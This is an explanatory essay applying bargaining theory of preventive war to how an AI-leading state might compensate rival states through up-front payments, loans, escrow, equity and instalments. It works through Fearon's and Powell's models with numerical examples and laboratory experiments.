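# Up-front payments, escrow and equity stakes as ways for an AI leader to compensate its rivals

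## Why a promise to share later may not be believed

A side payment is something of value that one party gives another to get it to accept an outcome it would otherwise resist. Governments, companies and political factions all make them. The idea comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because AI may make some states richer and stronger much faster than others, and the states that fall behind have reasons to obstruct the leaders and, for now, the means to do it.

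The leader is the state that is ahead in AI, or a leading company together with its home state, and it expects its bargaining power to grow. The rival is a state whose bargaining position will worsen if the leader succeeds. The rival can race to catch up, but it can also steal the leader's technology, sabotage its data centres or go to war while the odds are still tolerable. To avoid this, the leader may offer the rival part of the gains in exchange for its consent. The offer could be money, shares in the companies that own the AI systems, or use of the systems themselves.

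*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI-enabled weapons that would let one state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure in a single attack. It also describes a worse outcome, a "strategic monopoly", in which AI locates an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoots down its missiles, so that the threat of nuclear retaliation no longer protects the enemy. Such an outcome is commonly called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could get its way against all others and keep that position. It is uncertain whether AI will make any of this possible, but a rival has to plan for the chance that it will.

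Most of the leader's gains would arrive later, so the easy offer is a promise to share them if its rivals let it go ahead. But by then the leader will have the power to refuse, and a rival that foresees this will value the promise at little or nothing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because both know that one side will later gain by breaking it. The obvious remedy is a front-loaded transfer, a side payment made before the leader's bargaining power grows. Theorists of war worked out the simple arithmetic that determines how much the leader must pay early, and whether it can, well before anyone applied it to AI.

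### The puzzle of costly fighting

Because war is destructive, two states would both be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division a war would produce. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated this with $100 that two players may keep if they can agree on a split. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, half of $100 less the $20. Because a deal saves the $40 that war would cost them together, any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting would.

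The result needs only modest assumptions. Both sides must know that there is some true probability of victory, neither may like gambling on such stakes, and they must be able to divide what they are disputing. When the prize cannot be split, a side payment in cash can make up the difference. Fearon points out that princes once routinely bought, sold and partitioned land, that the United States purchased Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Nationalism has since made territory much harder to trade.

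States sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win, and the side with better information cannot share it. Before the war of 1904, Japan understood Russia's weaknesses in the Far East and the quality of its own army, while Russian leaders believed that Japan would never dare attack. Japan could hardly have proved its strength without spoiling its plans. Inspections and better intelligence can ease this kind of problem, but they cannot solve a commitment problem, which arises even when both sides have the same facts and interpret them the same way.

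Fearon allowed for another possible cause of war, a prize that cannot be divided. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that this is also a commitment problem. Two states that might fight over a sacred site would both be better off holding a lottery with the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the destruction. They cannot rely on the lottery because the loser may refuse to give up the site.

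### How a shift in power undoes the deal

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state bargain repeatedly over the same stakes. The declining state knows that once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. The most the rising state can offer today is all of today's stakes. If that concession plus the small share the declining state expects later is worth less than fighting now, while its odds are better, the declining state attacks.

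In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. It need not expect an attack, and neither side need be confused or unusually greedy. Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia did not want a war with Germany and Austria and might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have given way and Russia would have pushed further whatever it had promised, so the promise was hardly worth making. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it alone caused the war, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than yield to larger demands,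 its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to fight now.

In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell compared models of war with models of coups, civil wars and party politics and found the same structure in them. In the coup model, a poor majority governs when a recession strikes, and the rich would now lose little by overthrowing the government. The government would like to buy them off with low taxes, but it cannot set taxes below zero, so one year's concession is too small and it has to promise low taxes for years. When the economy recovers, the rich can no longer threaten a coup, and the government will raise taxes again. The rich foresee this and stage the coup during the recession. Because the payer cannot pay enough at once, it must spread the payments over what Powell calls a "concession phase", during which it grows strong enough to stop paying.

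Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, treats the limit on immediate payment as a kind of liquidity constraint. The leader in AI may expect to become enormously rich, but today it can hand over only what it owns or can borrow.

Powell's condition for when bargaining must fail compares two quantities. Let B be the present value of everything there is to divide, now and later. Let L be what the leader can secure for itself by fighting and R what the rival can secure by fighting, both measured today. Let L′ be what the leader could secure by fighting next year, and let d be the factor by which both sides discount next year's value. No peaceful bargain can hold if

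d × L′ − L > B − (L + R).

The leader cannot credibly offer its rivals enough to keep the peace if its power grows in one year by more than the saving from peace. That saving is the amount left over after each side has received what it would get from war.

Two states that deal with each other year after year in an unchanging setting can avoid this problem by threatening to punish whoever breaks the bargain, provided that both care enough about the future. Powell shows that his condition never holds in a setting that stays the same. A large shift in power breaks the arrangement because the side that is owed the money loses the means to punish the other for not paying.

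### A worked example

Suppose the leader and the rival divide a pie of size 1 every year forever. Both discount next year's value by a factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner takes the entire stream.

Today the leader would win a war with probability 0.5. War is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side, or 8 in total, while peace preserves 10. The rival will accept peace only if it receives a package worth at least 4.

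Next year the odds move in the leader's favour and stay there. Assume the later settlement gives the leader exactly what it could win by fighting and leaves the rest to the rival. The rival cannot count on more than this, because a leader left with less would do better to fight.

Suppose first that a modest shift raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.7. War would then bring the leader 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so the rival keeps 4 from next year onwards, worth 3.6 today. The rival needs 4 to forgo war, so the leader pays it the missing 0.4 out of this year's pie, and the peace holds.

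Now suppose the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.95. War would then be worth 8.5 to the leader, so the rival's later share falls to 1.5, which is worth 1.35 today. To match the 4 it expects from attacking, the rival would need 2.65 now. This year's pie is only 1, so even if the leader gave up all of it, the rival would be 1.65 short and would do better to attack.

Both sides lose from this. If the leader could hand over 2.65 today, the rival would have its 4 and the leader would keep the remaining 6, which is 50% more than it can expect from war. But the resources for that payment lie in the future, when the leader will control them. Powell's inequality gives the same result. The leader's power grows by 0.9 × 8.5 − 4 = 3.65 while peace saves only 2, so the excess is again 1.65.

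The dividing line follows by setting the best credible offer equal to the rival's value for war. If p is the leader's later chance of winning, the rival keeps 10 − (10p − 1) = 11 − 10p from next year on, and the offer just suffices when

1 + 0.9 × (11 − 10p) = 4,

which gives p of about 0.77. Below that the leader can buy peace out of current income. Above it, no promise that the rival can believe is large enough.

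The figure of 0.77 depends heavily on these assumptions, especially how the later gains are divided, and also on the cost of fighting. In Fearon's version, the risen state dictates terms, so the declining state gets only its own war value and the risen state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. On that assumption, even the rise to 0.7 leads to war, because the rival's later share would be 2, worth 1.8 today, and the leader would have to provide 2.2.

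| Change to the example | Later chance of winning above which the leader cannot credibly offer enough |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| The risen leader keeps the whole saving from peace | 0.57 |
| War costs each side 0.5 | 0.66 |
| War costs each side 2 | 0.98 |
| War costs each side 3 | No chance is high enough |

The leader can also compensate its rival more easily if power shifts slowly. Suppose that the leader's chance of winning a war climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 in four equal yearly steps instead of one jump. The leader could then give the rival up to the whole pie in each of the first four years, worth 3.44 today, and the rival's share after that would add 0.98. The total of 4.42 is more than the rival expects from war. The "year" in the example stands for the time before the leader's power arrives, so if AI progress shortens that time to a few months, the leader has only a few months of income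 to give away.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

Researchers disagree on whether shifts of this size occur between states, and on whether AI would bring one. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to start a war. Powell himself doubts how well his mechanism fits history. He suggests that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he concedes that plausible numbers for such a simple model are hard to find. The direct evidence he considers strongest concerns political parties that lock in their policies before losing office. In the later survey he adds that states can soften a shock by moving resources from civilian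 to military use, another reason to suspect that very large and sudden shifts are uncommon.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals will meet any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, from covert interference with the training of AI systems to physical strikes on data centres, and they hold that the great powers are already in this position. In the example, a bargain becomes harder to reach if sabotage reduces each side's loss from an attack. If that loss is 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.66. As precedents they mention Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, nor did the preventive war that President Eisenhower contemplated in a 1953 letter, which Powell quotes. These episodes are good evidence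 that people in and around governments consider preventive attacks when a rival is about to gain a new kind of weapon, but weak evidence that governments carry them out.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a similar but more guarded warning in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue against the view that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. That view assumes that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a rival government would do. It might well conclude that a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

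Their paper also describes what would weaken the motive to attack. A rival that does not understand the stakes, or does not know about the project, has no reason to attack, although Katzke and Futerman think a project this large could hardly stay secret. A rival that is close behind may prefer to try to win the race. If the gains come gradually, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, other states can use their own AI to keep rough parity, and the sudden shift never happens. A strike on American facilities would also risk nuclear retaliation, which Katzke and Futerman regard as comparable to the threat the attacker wants to remove.

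In the table, when war costs each side 3, no shift in the odds is large enough to make the rival fight. But this assumes that war stays equally costly for the leader after the shift, and a decisive advantage would make it less costly. If war costs each side 3 today but would cost the leader nothing once AI had neutralised the rival's missiles, and the leader's later chance of winning is 0.95, the rival's future share falls to 0.5. The best credible offer is then worth 1.45 to the rival, less than the 2 it can expect from war now, so it fights. Nuclear weapons keep the peace in this example only while the rival expects them to keep working. Much of the disagreement about AI and preventive war depends on that expectation and on how many years the leader's rise would take, and nobody can yet measure either.

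### Ways to close the gap

If the leader's chance rises to 0.95, the rival needs 1.65 more than the leader can pay out of this year's income. The leader can look for the missing amount in several places.

The leader can borrow against its future gains. Powell notes in a footnote that access to capital markets, or aid from third parties, would ease the problem by increasing what the payer can hand over at once, though a lender would have to trust the leader to repay.

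The leader can place assets with a custodian, a third party that holds them in escrow until stated conditions are met or in trust for the rival's benefit. It can also give or sell the rival shares in its AI companies, on terms that neither the companies nor their home state can lawfully undo. Both devices are meant to turn a promise of later income into something the rival already owns. In the example, the rival needs a later share of 3.33 to keep the peace, even after receiving this year's whole pie, but the leader would concede only 1.5 once it had risen. Claims on at least another 1.83, out of a later total of 10, must therefore be out of the leader's reach. Respecting those claims would leave the leader with 6.67, while a war for everything would bring it 8.5. The leader will thus be tempted to seize the assets, so these devices work only if it cannot do so, even by force, after it has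 grown stronger.

Finally, the leader can compensate the rival by sharing capability, which reduces the leader's later chance of winning. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. In the classical balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let the others make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this custom in the same way. Suppose that the leader shares enough computing power or AI technology to bring its later chance of winning down from 0.95 to 0.75. The rival's later share rises to 3.5, worth 3.15 today, and the leader can cover the remaining 0.85 from current income. The leader still ends up with 6, as it would if it had paid the full 2.65 in cash, so in the model it loses nothing by being less dominant. But the transfer has to last. If the leader can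 switch the capability off, or will soon build something that makes it obsolete, the rival has to expect the leader's chance of winning to return to 0.95.

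## Paying rivals early, in instalments or with borrowed money

In the earlier example, the leader's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 0.5 to 0.95, and even the whole of this year's pie leaves the rival 1.65 short of what it needs. By next year the leader could cover that sum several times over. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, describe such a state as illiquid but not insolvent, and work out what changes if it can borrow. In their illustration, the yearly discount factor is 0.95, war costs half a year's pie, and the rising state will soon have an even chance of winning. It could then secure about nine of today's pies by fighting. Models that let it hand over only this year's income therefore count about a tenth of what it might be able to offer.

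### Filling the gap with a loan

Krainin and colleagues add a bond market to the usual model. The leader sells bonds, gives the proceeds to the rival along with this year's pie, and repays the bondholders next year from the larger share that its new strength brings. Let s be the leader's chance of winning today, θs its chance after the shift, ρ the probability that the shift happens at all, β the discount factor and κ the cost of war to each side. The smallest loan that keeps the peace is

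βρ(θ − 1)s ÷ (1 − β) − s − (1 + β)κ.

The first term is the present value of what the rival expects to lose to the shift. The other two are its gains from peace. It gets all of this year's pie, whereas in a war it would lose, on average, a fraction s of it, and it benefits from the fighting that the two sides avoid. With the earlier example's numbers (s = 0.5, θ = 1.9, ρ = 1, β = 0.9, κ = 1), the formula gives 4.05 − 0.5 − 1.9 = 1.65, exactly the shortfall.

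At 15% interest, the leader would owe 1.90 next year, when its position will be worth 8.5. After repaying the loan, it would keep the equivalent of 5.94 today, compared with the 4 it could expect from war.

War remains possible in the model because either the leader or the lender may refuse the loan. The leader refuses when interest would use up everything it gains from peace. In the example, this happens at an interest rate of about 146%, but the threshold falls as the necessary loan grows. The lender refuses when the leader would owe more than its strength will let it extract from the rival next year, since that is the most it could repay.

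The lender's difficulty is greatest when the shift is uncertain. Suppose a leader has a 0.15 chance of winning today. In one case, that chance is certain to rise to 0.55. In the other, it is equally likely to rise to 0.95 or stay at 0.15. The rival loses the same amount on average and needs a loan of 1.55 either way. If the shift is certain, the leader owes 1.78 next year at 15% interest. If it is a coin toss, the lender expects a default half the time and asks for twice as much, 3.57. The most the leader could pay rises by less than that, from 4.5 to 8.5. Krainin and colleagues conclude that unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous, and suggest that this is why nuclear weapons programmes cause more trouble than purchases of ordinary arms. A bid for a decisive strategic advantage through AI looks much more like the nuclear case.

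The result is less secure than it looks because the manuscript compares next year's repayment at face value with next year's income discounted to today. If both are measured at the same date, a leader that cares only about its average payoff always gives up on the loan before the lender does, and the risk of failure makes no difference for a given average shift. The result still holds if lenders strongly dislike a large chance of losing everything, as many real lenders do.

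Higher interest rates make war more likely because lenders who can earn more elsewhere charge the leader more, and at some point it would rather fight than borrow to pay its rival. Krainin and colleagues mention that American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, when Germany depended on American loans to pay reparations, but they leave the detailed history to others. The published version, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), presents evidence on interest rates from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. Direct cases are hard to identify because states borrow all the time and rarely earmark a loan for buying off an opponent.

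### Who could lend to an AI leader?

If the leader borrows to pay its rival up front, the rival keeps the cash whatever the leader does later, and the lenders bear the risk that the leader won't repay them once it has grown stronger. Krainin and colleagues assume that the leader repays whenever it can. They call this a "stark simplification" but defend it by arguing that a state that defaults loses access to credit it will want for other purposes, including the next crisis. This argument fits an ordinary rising power better than a leader that expects AI to put it beyond challenge, because such a leader has less reason to care whether anyone will lend to it again.

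They also assume that the lender is an outside actor that no state can attack, and they call its funds outside money. Inside money comes from states connected to the leader or the rival by a chain of possible wars. Krainin and colleagues prove that preventive war can still occur when such states lend to one another. A state strong enough to refuse a promised transfer is also strong enough to refuse to repay a loan, and the lenders have nothing else to withhold from it.

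Investors in AI companies, like the outside lenders, pay now for profits that will come later. Because a share promises no fixed sum, the company would not default if its lead never materialised. It could in principle sell extra shares and pass the proceeds to a rival state. But investors' money normally pays for chips and data centres, which hasten the shift in power. Shareholders would finance a payment to a foreign government only if they thought it cheaper than the attack it prevented, and each would prefer the others to pay. A company's market value also overstates what it could raise quickly, since selling a large block of new shares at once usually lowers the price.

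Whether these investors count as outsiders depends on where they live and which countries the leader expects to gain an advantage over. The leader's own government can already tax or borrow its citizens' savings, so on Krainin and colleagues' reasoning those savings are part of the pie from the start. They make this year's pie larger, but they are finite. A pension fund in a distant neutral country is a true outside lender if the leader is gaining on only one rival. If the leader expects an advantage over every country, there are no true outside lenders. So outside money is scarcest for the leader whose promises are hardest to believe. A rival that buys the shares itself still depends on a promise from a state that will be able to break it.

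Collateral for the loan helps only if the lender can collect it. Pflueger and Yared (2025) model states that pay for their armies with taxes and foreign borrowing. They note that the Confederacy had trouble guaranteeing its cotton-backed bonds in the American Civil War because the Union navy was blockading its ports.

Credit can also finance a war. Slantchev (2012) observes in *Borrowed Power* that states are more likely to default after losing a war than after winning one or keeping the peace, so debt costs more to service in peace. A state that borrows heavily to arm can end up unable to cover its debts under any settlement its opponent would accept. A leader that borrows both to build up its strength and to pay for its rivals' consent uses the same lenders for opposite purposes.

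### The case for paying late

Research on agreements that no court can enforce supports nearly the opposite timing. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) studies a principal who will honour today's terms and an agent who may take the benefits and walk away. Any efficient agreement that keeps the agent from walking away must eventually reach the phase that is best for the agent. In one example, an employee works hard for little at first and is well rewarded later, and the prospect of that reward prevents shirking.

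In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, a 1990 working paper published in a journal in 1994, Thomas and Worrall apply the same idea to companies that invest abroad. They cite a count of at least 1,535 firms that governments in 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. In their model, the host government can seize a whole year's output, and the company can respond only by never investing again. If the company delays its payments to the government, the government has more to lose from a seizure as those payments come due, so the company can safely invest more. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) find a similar remedy for sellers tempted to "take-the-money-and-run", in which the buyer holds back payment until later in the relationship.

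A threat to withhold payments works only while there are payments left to withhold. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka for nationalising the facilities of American oil companies. According to Thomas and Worrall, the Sri Lankan government then nationalised virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities, because it had already lost the aid.

In the AI case, both parties are tempted to break the agreement. Once the leader is strong, it will want to stop paying, which is a reason to pay early. Until then, the rival can accept money and still attack or race, which is a reason to pay late. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, model two partners who can each seize the joint gains, and they find that investments and shares settle into a steady pattern. The partners in that model continue to need each other, however. An AI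 leader may stop needing its rival's cooperation altogether, and then it has no future reward for continuing to pay.

### Paying in steps

The objection to paying early is that the rival can keep the money and attack anyway. Suppose the leader pays the full 2.65 at the start of the year, while the odds in a war are still even. The rest of the stream is worth 9 today. A rival that attacks wins it half the time and loses 1 in the fighting, so attacking is worth 3.5. If it keeps its word, it receives later shares worth only 1.35, so it does better to attack.

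Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, propose paying in a continuous stream instead of a single sum. In their model, one country may start a war at any moment, and the other, which would lose from a war, can adjust its rate of payment. The potential attacker holds off as long as the payments still to come are worth more to it than a war. The payer keeps paying as long as the payments cost it less than a war would, provided it believes that any cut would start one. Schwarz and Sonin note that a number of medieval cities bought peace through annual contributions to stronger neighbours. A single large payment buys peace only if receiving it makes war less attractive to the recipient, as in the legend they mention that the Romans gave Attila all their gold and so left him less to conquer.

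Their model has no built-in trend in power, but the idea also applies to the leader and the rival if the odds shift gradually. When the leader's chance of winning is p, an attack is worth 9 − 10p to the rival. This value starts at 4 and falls by 0.1 for every percentage point that the leader's chance rises, so the leader can pay 0.1 for each point, ignoring interest within the year. When its chance reaches 0.65, it has paid 1.5 and an attack is worth 2.5 to the rival. The rival still has 1.15 in payments to come, plus the 1.35 it will get afterwards, so it gains nothing by attacking. If the leader stopped paying, the rival would attack and the war would cost the two of them 2 in total, so the leader does better to pay. Payments end once an attack is worth no more than the 1.35 the rival will get afterwards.

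This works only if the instalments can be as small as the steps in which power shifts. If power moves in jumps, one side has to trust the other at each jump. If the leader pays just before a jump, the rival can take the money and attack. If the leader is due to pay just after, it can keep the money, because the jump has reduced the rival's threat by the same amount. The table gives the sum at risk in the example.

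| Number of equal jumps in which the leader's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.95 | Largest sum one side must trust the other with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.10 |

A leader whose power arrives in one jump gains nothing from paying in instalments, and the two sides need a third party to hold the money while the odds change. Paying in instalments within the year also leaves the total at 2.65, so the leader still has to borrow.

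Instalments give the leader some protection against a rival that takes the money and then races to develop AI anyway. If the leader pays for each percentage point by which its odds of winning a war improve, it owes nothing further when the rival's own AI programme keeps those odds level. But nobody can observe the odds of a war that has not happened, so payments would have to depend on something visible, such as the computing power the leader has installed. The two sides could then disagree about how much each increase shifted the balance of power. The rival could also race in secret and keep collecting payments until the leader found out.

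A rival paid in instalments may also use threats to extract more money. Schwarz and Sonin show that a state can extract payments by taking small actions that might start a war, even if war would hurt it too and an outright threat of war would not be credible. It could take nearly everything the victim would lose in a war. Their example is the French diplomat d'Éon, who blackmailed Louis XV by publishing hints of secret letters about an invasion of England. Publishing everything would have ruined d'Éon as well, but small leaks did d'Éon little harm, and the king gave in. A rival that can disrupt data centres a little at a time could make this kind of threat. It could keep demanding money after the agreed schedule ends, although in the example its leverage shrinks as the leader grows stronger.

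### What the money is worth to the rival

So far, the assumption has been that the rival keeps whatever it receives. Krainin and colleagues assume the same in their main model, in which a state that loses a war can still consume its domestic resources. In their appendix, they instead assume that the victors divide the resources of a state they have disarmed. The second assumption is the safer one for a rival that would face an overwhelmingly stronger leader.

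Suppose the rival spends half of what it receives at once and saves the rest. Next year the leader would win a war with probability 0.95, so it could demand 95% of the savings by threatening one. For the payment to be worth 2.65 to the rival, the leader must therefore pay about 5.05. The leader would get 2.40 back later and end up no worse off, but it has to raise nearly twice as much at the start, which tightens the liquidity constraint. If the rival saved everything, the leader would have to pay 53.

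The rival therefore gains most by spending the money on things the leader cannot take back, such as food, medicine or higher living standards now. Foreign bank deposits are among the worst choices, since the leader may be able to freeze them without a war. Roads and factories are in between, because a stronger state cannot easily take them away but may be able to stop the owner from profiting from them. Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that powerful states hold back the growth of weaker ones when they fear that this growth will undermine their security, and that a weaker state may go to war to escape these limits. A leader with such fears has a reason to interfere with the investments its payment was meant to finance.

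The rival may also spend the money on arms. Schwarz and Sonin allow for this by letting each payment improve the recipient's prospects in war. In one of their illustrations, war would bring the recipient an income of 1 a year if it had received no payments, and more if it had. The payments that keep the peace then rise towards about 1.62 a year, over 60% more than if the money had no military use. Peace still holds because each side values every unit of money equally. If each further loss hurts the payer more than the last, a peaceful schedule may not exist. In their example of this, the recipient's demands grow without limit, and the payer does better to fight at once.

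Arms could also help a deal last. If they still work after the shift, they lower the leader's later chance of winning, as shared AI technology would, and so protect both the rival's savings and its future share. But arms that the rival can use this year also raise the value of attacking this year, so the leader must pay more to prevent an attack. If the leader's AI will soon make the arms useless, the rival will have spent the money and have nothing to defend itself with when the leader makes its demands.

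## Laboratory games in which players can buy off an opponent

Bargaining models assume that both sides work out what they would get from a fight and act accordingly. Economists and political scientists have tested this assumption by having students play simple bargaining games for money. One player offers the other a payment, and the other either accepts it or fights. Fighting destroys part of what they could have shared. In some games, the player making the offers also grows stronger as play goes on, as an AI leader would.

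### Paying someone who can still attack

A rival can take a payment and attack anyway. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, measured how often people do this when the two sides remain equally strong. In their experiment, 104 undergraduates at an American university played 30 rounds with randomly changing partners. In each round, two students competed for a prize of 60 points, worth $2 if the round counted for payment. Each chose how much to spend on the contest, and a player's chance of winning was their share of the total spending. Neither got the spending back. If both maximize their expected earnings, each spends 15 points and comes out 15 ahead on average.

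The students fought much harder than that. When they could not buy each other off, they spent 29.3 points each, leaving the pair with an average combined gain of 1.4 points from a prize of 60.

In another version of the game, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out, and a recipient who accepted had to do so. In theory, the payer should offer 15 and the recipient should accept. Offers averaged 26.2, but recipients turned down 32.5% of them. They accepted 17% of offers up to 20, 69% of those between 20 and 40, and every offer above 40. The average rejected offer was 23.3, although players who went on to compete gained only about 3.5 points each. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and that others resent an unequal split proposed by someone who got the better role by chance.

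Peace was much rarer when the recipient could take the money and compete anyway. A recipient who cares only about money will always do both, so a payer who foresees this should offer nothing. Payers still made offers in 68.5% of rounds, and the average offer was 11 points, counting rounds without an offer as zero. Peace followed in only 14% of rounds. Recipients accepted 327 of the 370 offers, so at most about a quarter of those who took the money stayed out of the contest. The payments that led to peace were larger, averaging 24.8 points.

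The other payers did badly, giving up nearly 40 points for roughly even odds of winning 60. They handed over 14.9 points on average and then spent another 24.9 on the contest. But players spent less on the contests, 24 points each instead of 29.3, and this reduction accounts for 61% of what the pairs gained from being able to make non-binding offers. The counterpart in AI would be a rival that takes the money and keeps racing, but with less effort.

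### Paying before the shift in power

In *Preventive Wars*, a University of Nottingham working paper, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) built a shift in power into the game. The 470 participants, students in Nanjing, played in pairs as leader and rival, though the instructions called them only Person A and Person B. In each of two stages, the leader proposed a split of 10 tokens and the rival accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, gave the winner all 20, and cancelled any earlier split. The rival's chance of winning fell from 0.8 in the first stage to 0.3 in the second.

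In the first stage, a fight is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the rival, but the leader has only 10 to give. By the second stage, a fight is worth only 1 token to the rival, so the leader has no reason to offer any more. This leaves the rival one token short, so in theory it always fights in the first stage.

Rivals fought in 56.6% of first stages. Most leaders made large offers to prevent this, averaging 8.3 tokens and reaching the full 10 in 54.3% of rounds. Once the odds had shifted in their favor, leaders offered an average of 0.47 tokens. In the first stage, each leader also announced a non-binding plan for its second-stage offer, but these announcements had no measurable effect on whether the rival fought.

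Even when the leader offered all 10 tokens, rivals fought 46.8% of the time. The rest of the time, they accepted the 10 tokens instead of a gamble that paid 15 with probability 0.8 and lost 5 otherwise, an average gain of 11. Abbink and colleagues think that some of the students who accepted disliked the risk, and that others saw 10 out of 20 as a fair share.

They then varied the game. The last column of the table gives the rate of fighting after the leader had offered the whole first pie, except where the leader could bind itself.

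| Version of the game | Value of an early fight to the rival | Prediction | Rivals that fought in the first stage | After a full offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | Fight | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Rival's early chance of winning is 0.7 | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Fighting costs each side 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs each side 1 | 15 | Fight | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Players can exchange messages | 11 | Fight | 28.9% | 23.1% |
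| Same pair and roles for 20 rounds | 11 | Fight | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Leader's second offer is binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | 31.8% (offers totalling 11 or more) |

The theory correctly predicts which way the rates move each time the stakes of a fight change, but it predicts rates of 0% or 100%, and the observed rates are much closer together. It also underestimates how much a rival must be paid not to fight. When fighting cost 9 tokens, a rival should have accepted any offer of at least 7, yet rivals held out for 10. Leaders learned to offer 10, and fighting almost disappeared in the later rounds. In the American experiment, too, the average binding offer was closer to half the prize than to the predicted quarter. A leader that offers the least its rival should accept in theory will probably offer too little.

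An even split does not satisfy every rival, though. When fighting cost only 1 token, most rivals refused the full 10 and fought for an expected 15. Sabotage that a rival could carry out with few resources would resemble this version of the game.

Rivals that accepted the early payment mostly kept the peace afterwards. In the basic game, 11.0% of them fought in the second stage, nearly always because the leader had offered less than 10 in total. But the rules discouraged fighting at that stage, because a rival that fought gave up the first payment and faced worse odds. Neither deterrent applies to a state that has just received cash up front.

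### A promise that the leader cannot break

In one version, the computer carried out whatever the leader had planned for the second stage, which made the promise at least as secure as any escrow account. The leader could then promise the missing token, so in theory it offers 11 tokens over the two stages and the rival never fights.

Giving leaders the power to commit reduced the rate of fighting only from 56.6% to 44.3%. Part of the reason is that leaders offered less than 11 in 42.2% of rounds, and rivals fought in 59.8% of those. But rivals also fought in 31.8% of the rounds with offers of 11 or more, even though accepting gave them at least as much as they could expect from fighting, without the risk. Leaders who offered more than 11 reduced their own gains. The whole benefit of commitment went to the rivals, whose average earnings rose from 10.2 tokens to 11.8, while leaders earned 3.6,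 about the same as the 3.7 they had earned without it.

Two minutes of written messages before each round did more to prevent fighting than the binding plan did, although nothing the players wrote was enforceable. In these rounds, leaders tended to offer either 10 tokens at once or 5 in each stage. Rivals rejected a first offer of 5 only 31.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% when they could not exchange messages. A rival that accepts 5 now must expect the leader to pay again after the odds have turned. Most leaders seem to have done so, since rivals that accepted the first offer earned about 10 tokens on average.

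This is the experiment's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes a leader will keep its word, but the second payment cost the leader only 5 tokens, about 15 US cents. The reward for breaking a promise to share the gains from AI could be larger than any that a state has faced before.

Abbink and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and two co-authors in which players could settle a dispute with a coin flip. The option could reduce the rate of conflict even though either player could refuse to accept the result. Powell's argument that the loser of a lottery will not give up the prize is thus too pessimistic about some people, at least when little is at stake.

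### The length of the future

In most experiments on cooperation, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model of preventive war, in which a longer future should make conflict more likely because a rival that will be weak for a long time has more to lose from letting the leader rise.

In Tingley's experiment, 72 students played a game in which players divided $1 in each period. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner collected the whole dollar in every period that followed. The leader had a 0.3 chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 0.7 chance after that. After each period, the computer continued the game with a probability of 0.3 for half of the students and 0.7 for the rest, so the game lasted an average of 1.4 periods for the first group and 3.3 for the second.

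In the short game, the leader can prevent a fight by offering the rival 73 cents in the first period. In the long game, fighting at once is worth about $2.13 to the rival. The whole first dollar plus the shares it can expect later are worth only $1.56, so the rival should reject any offer.

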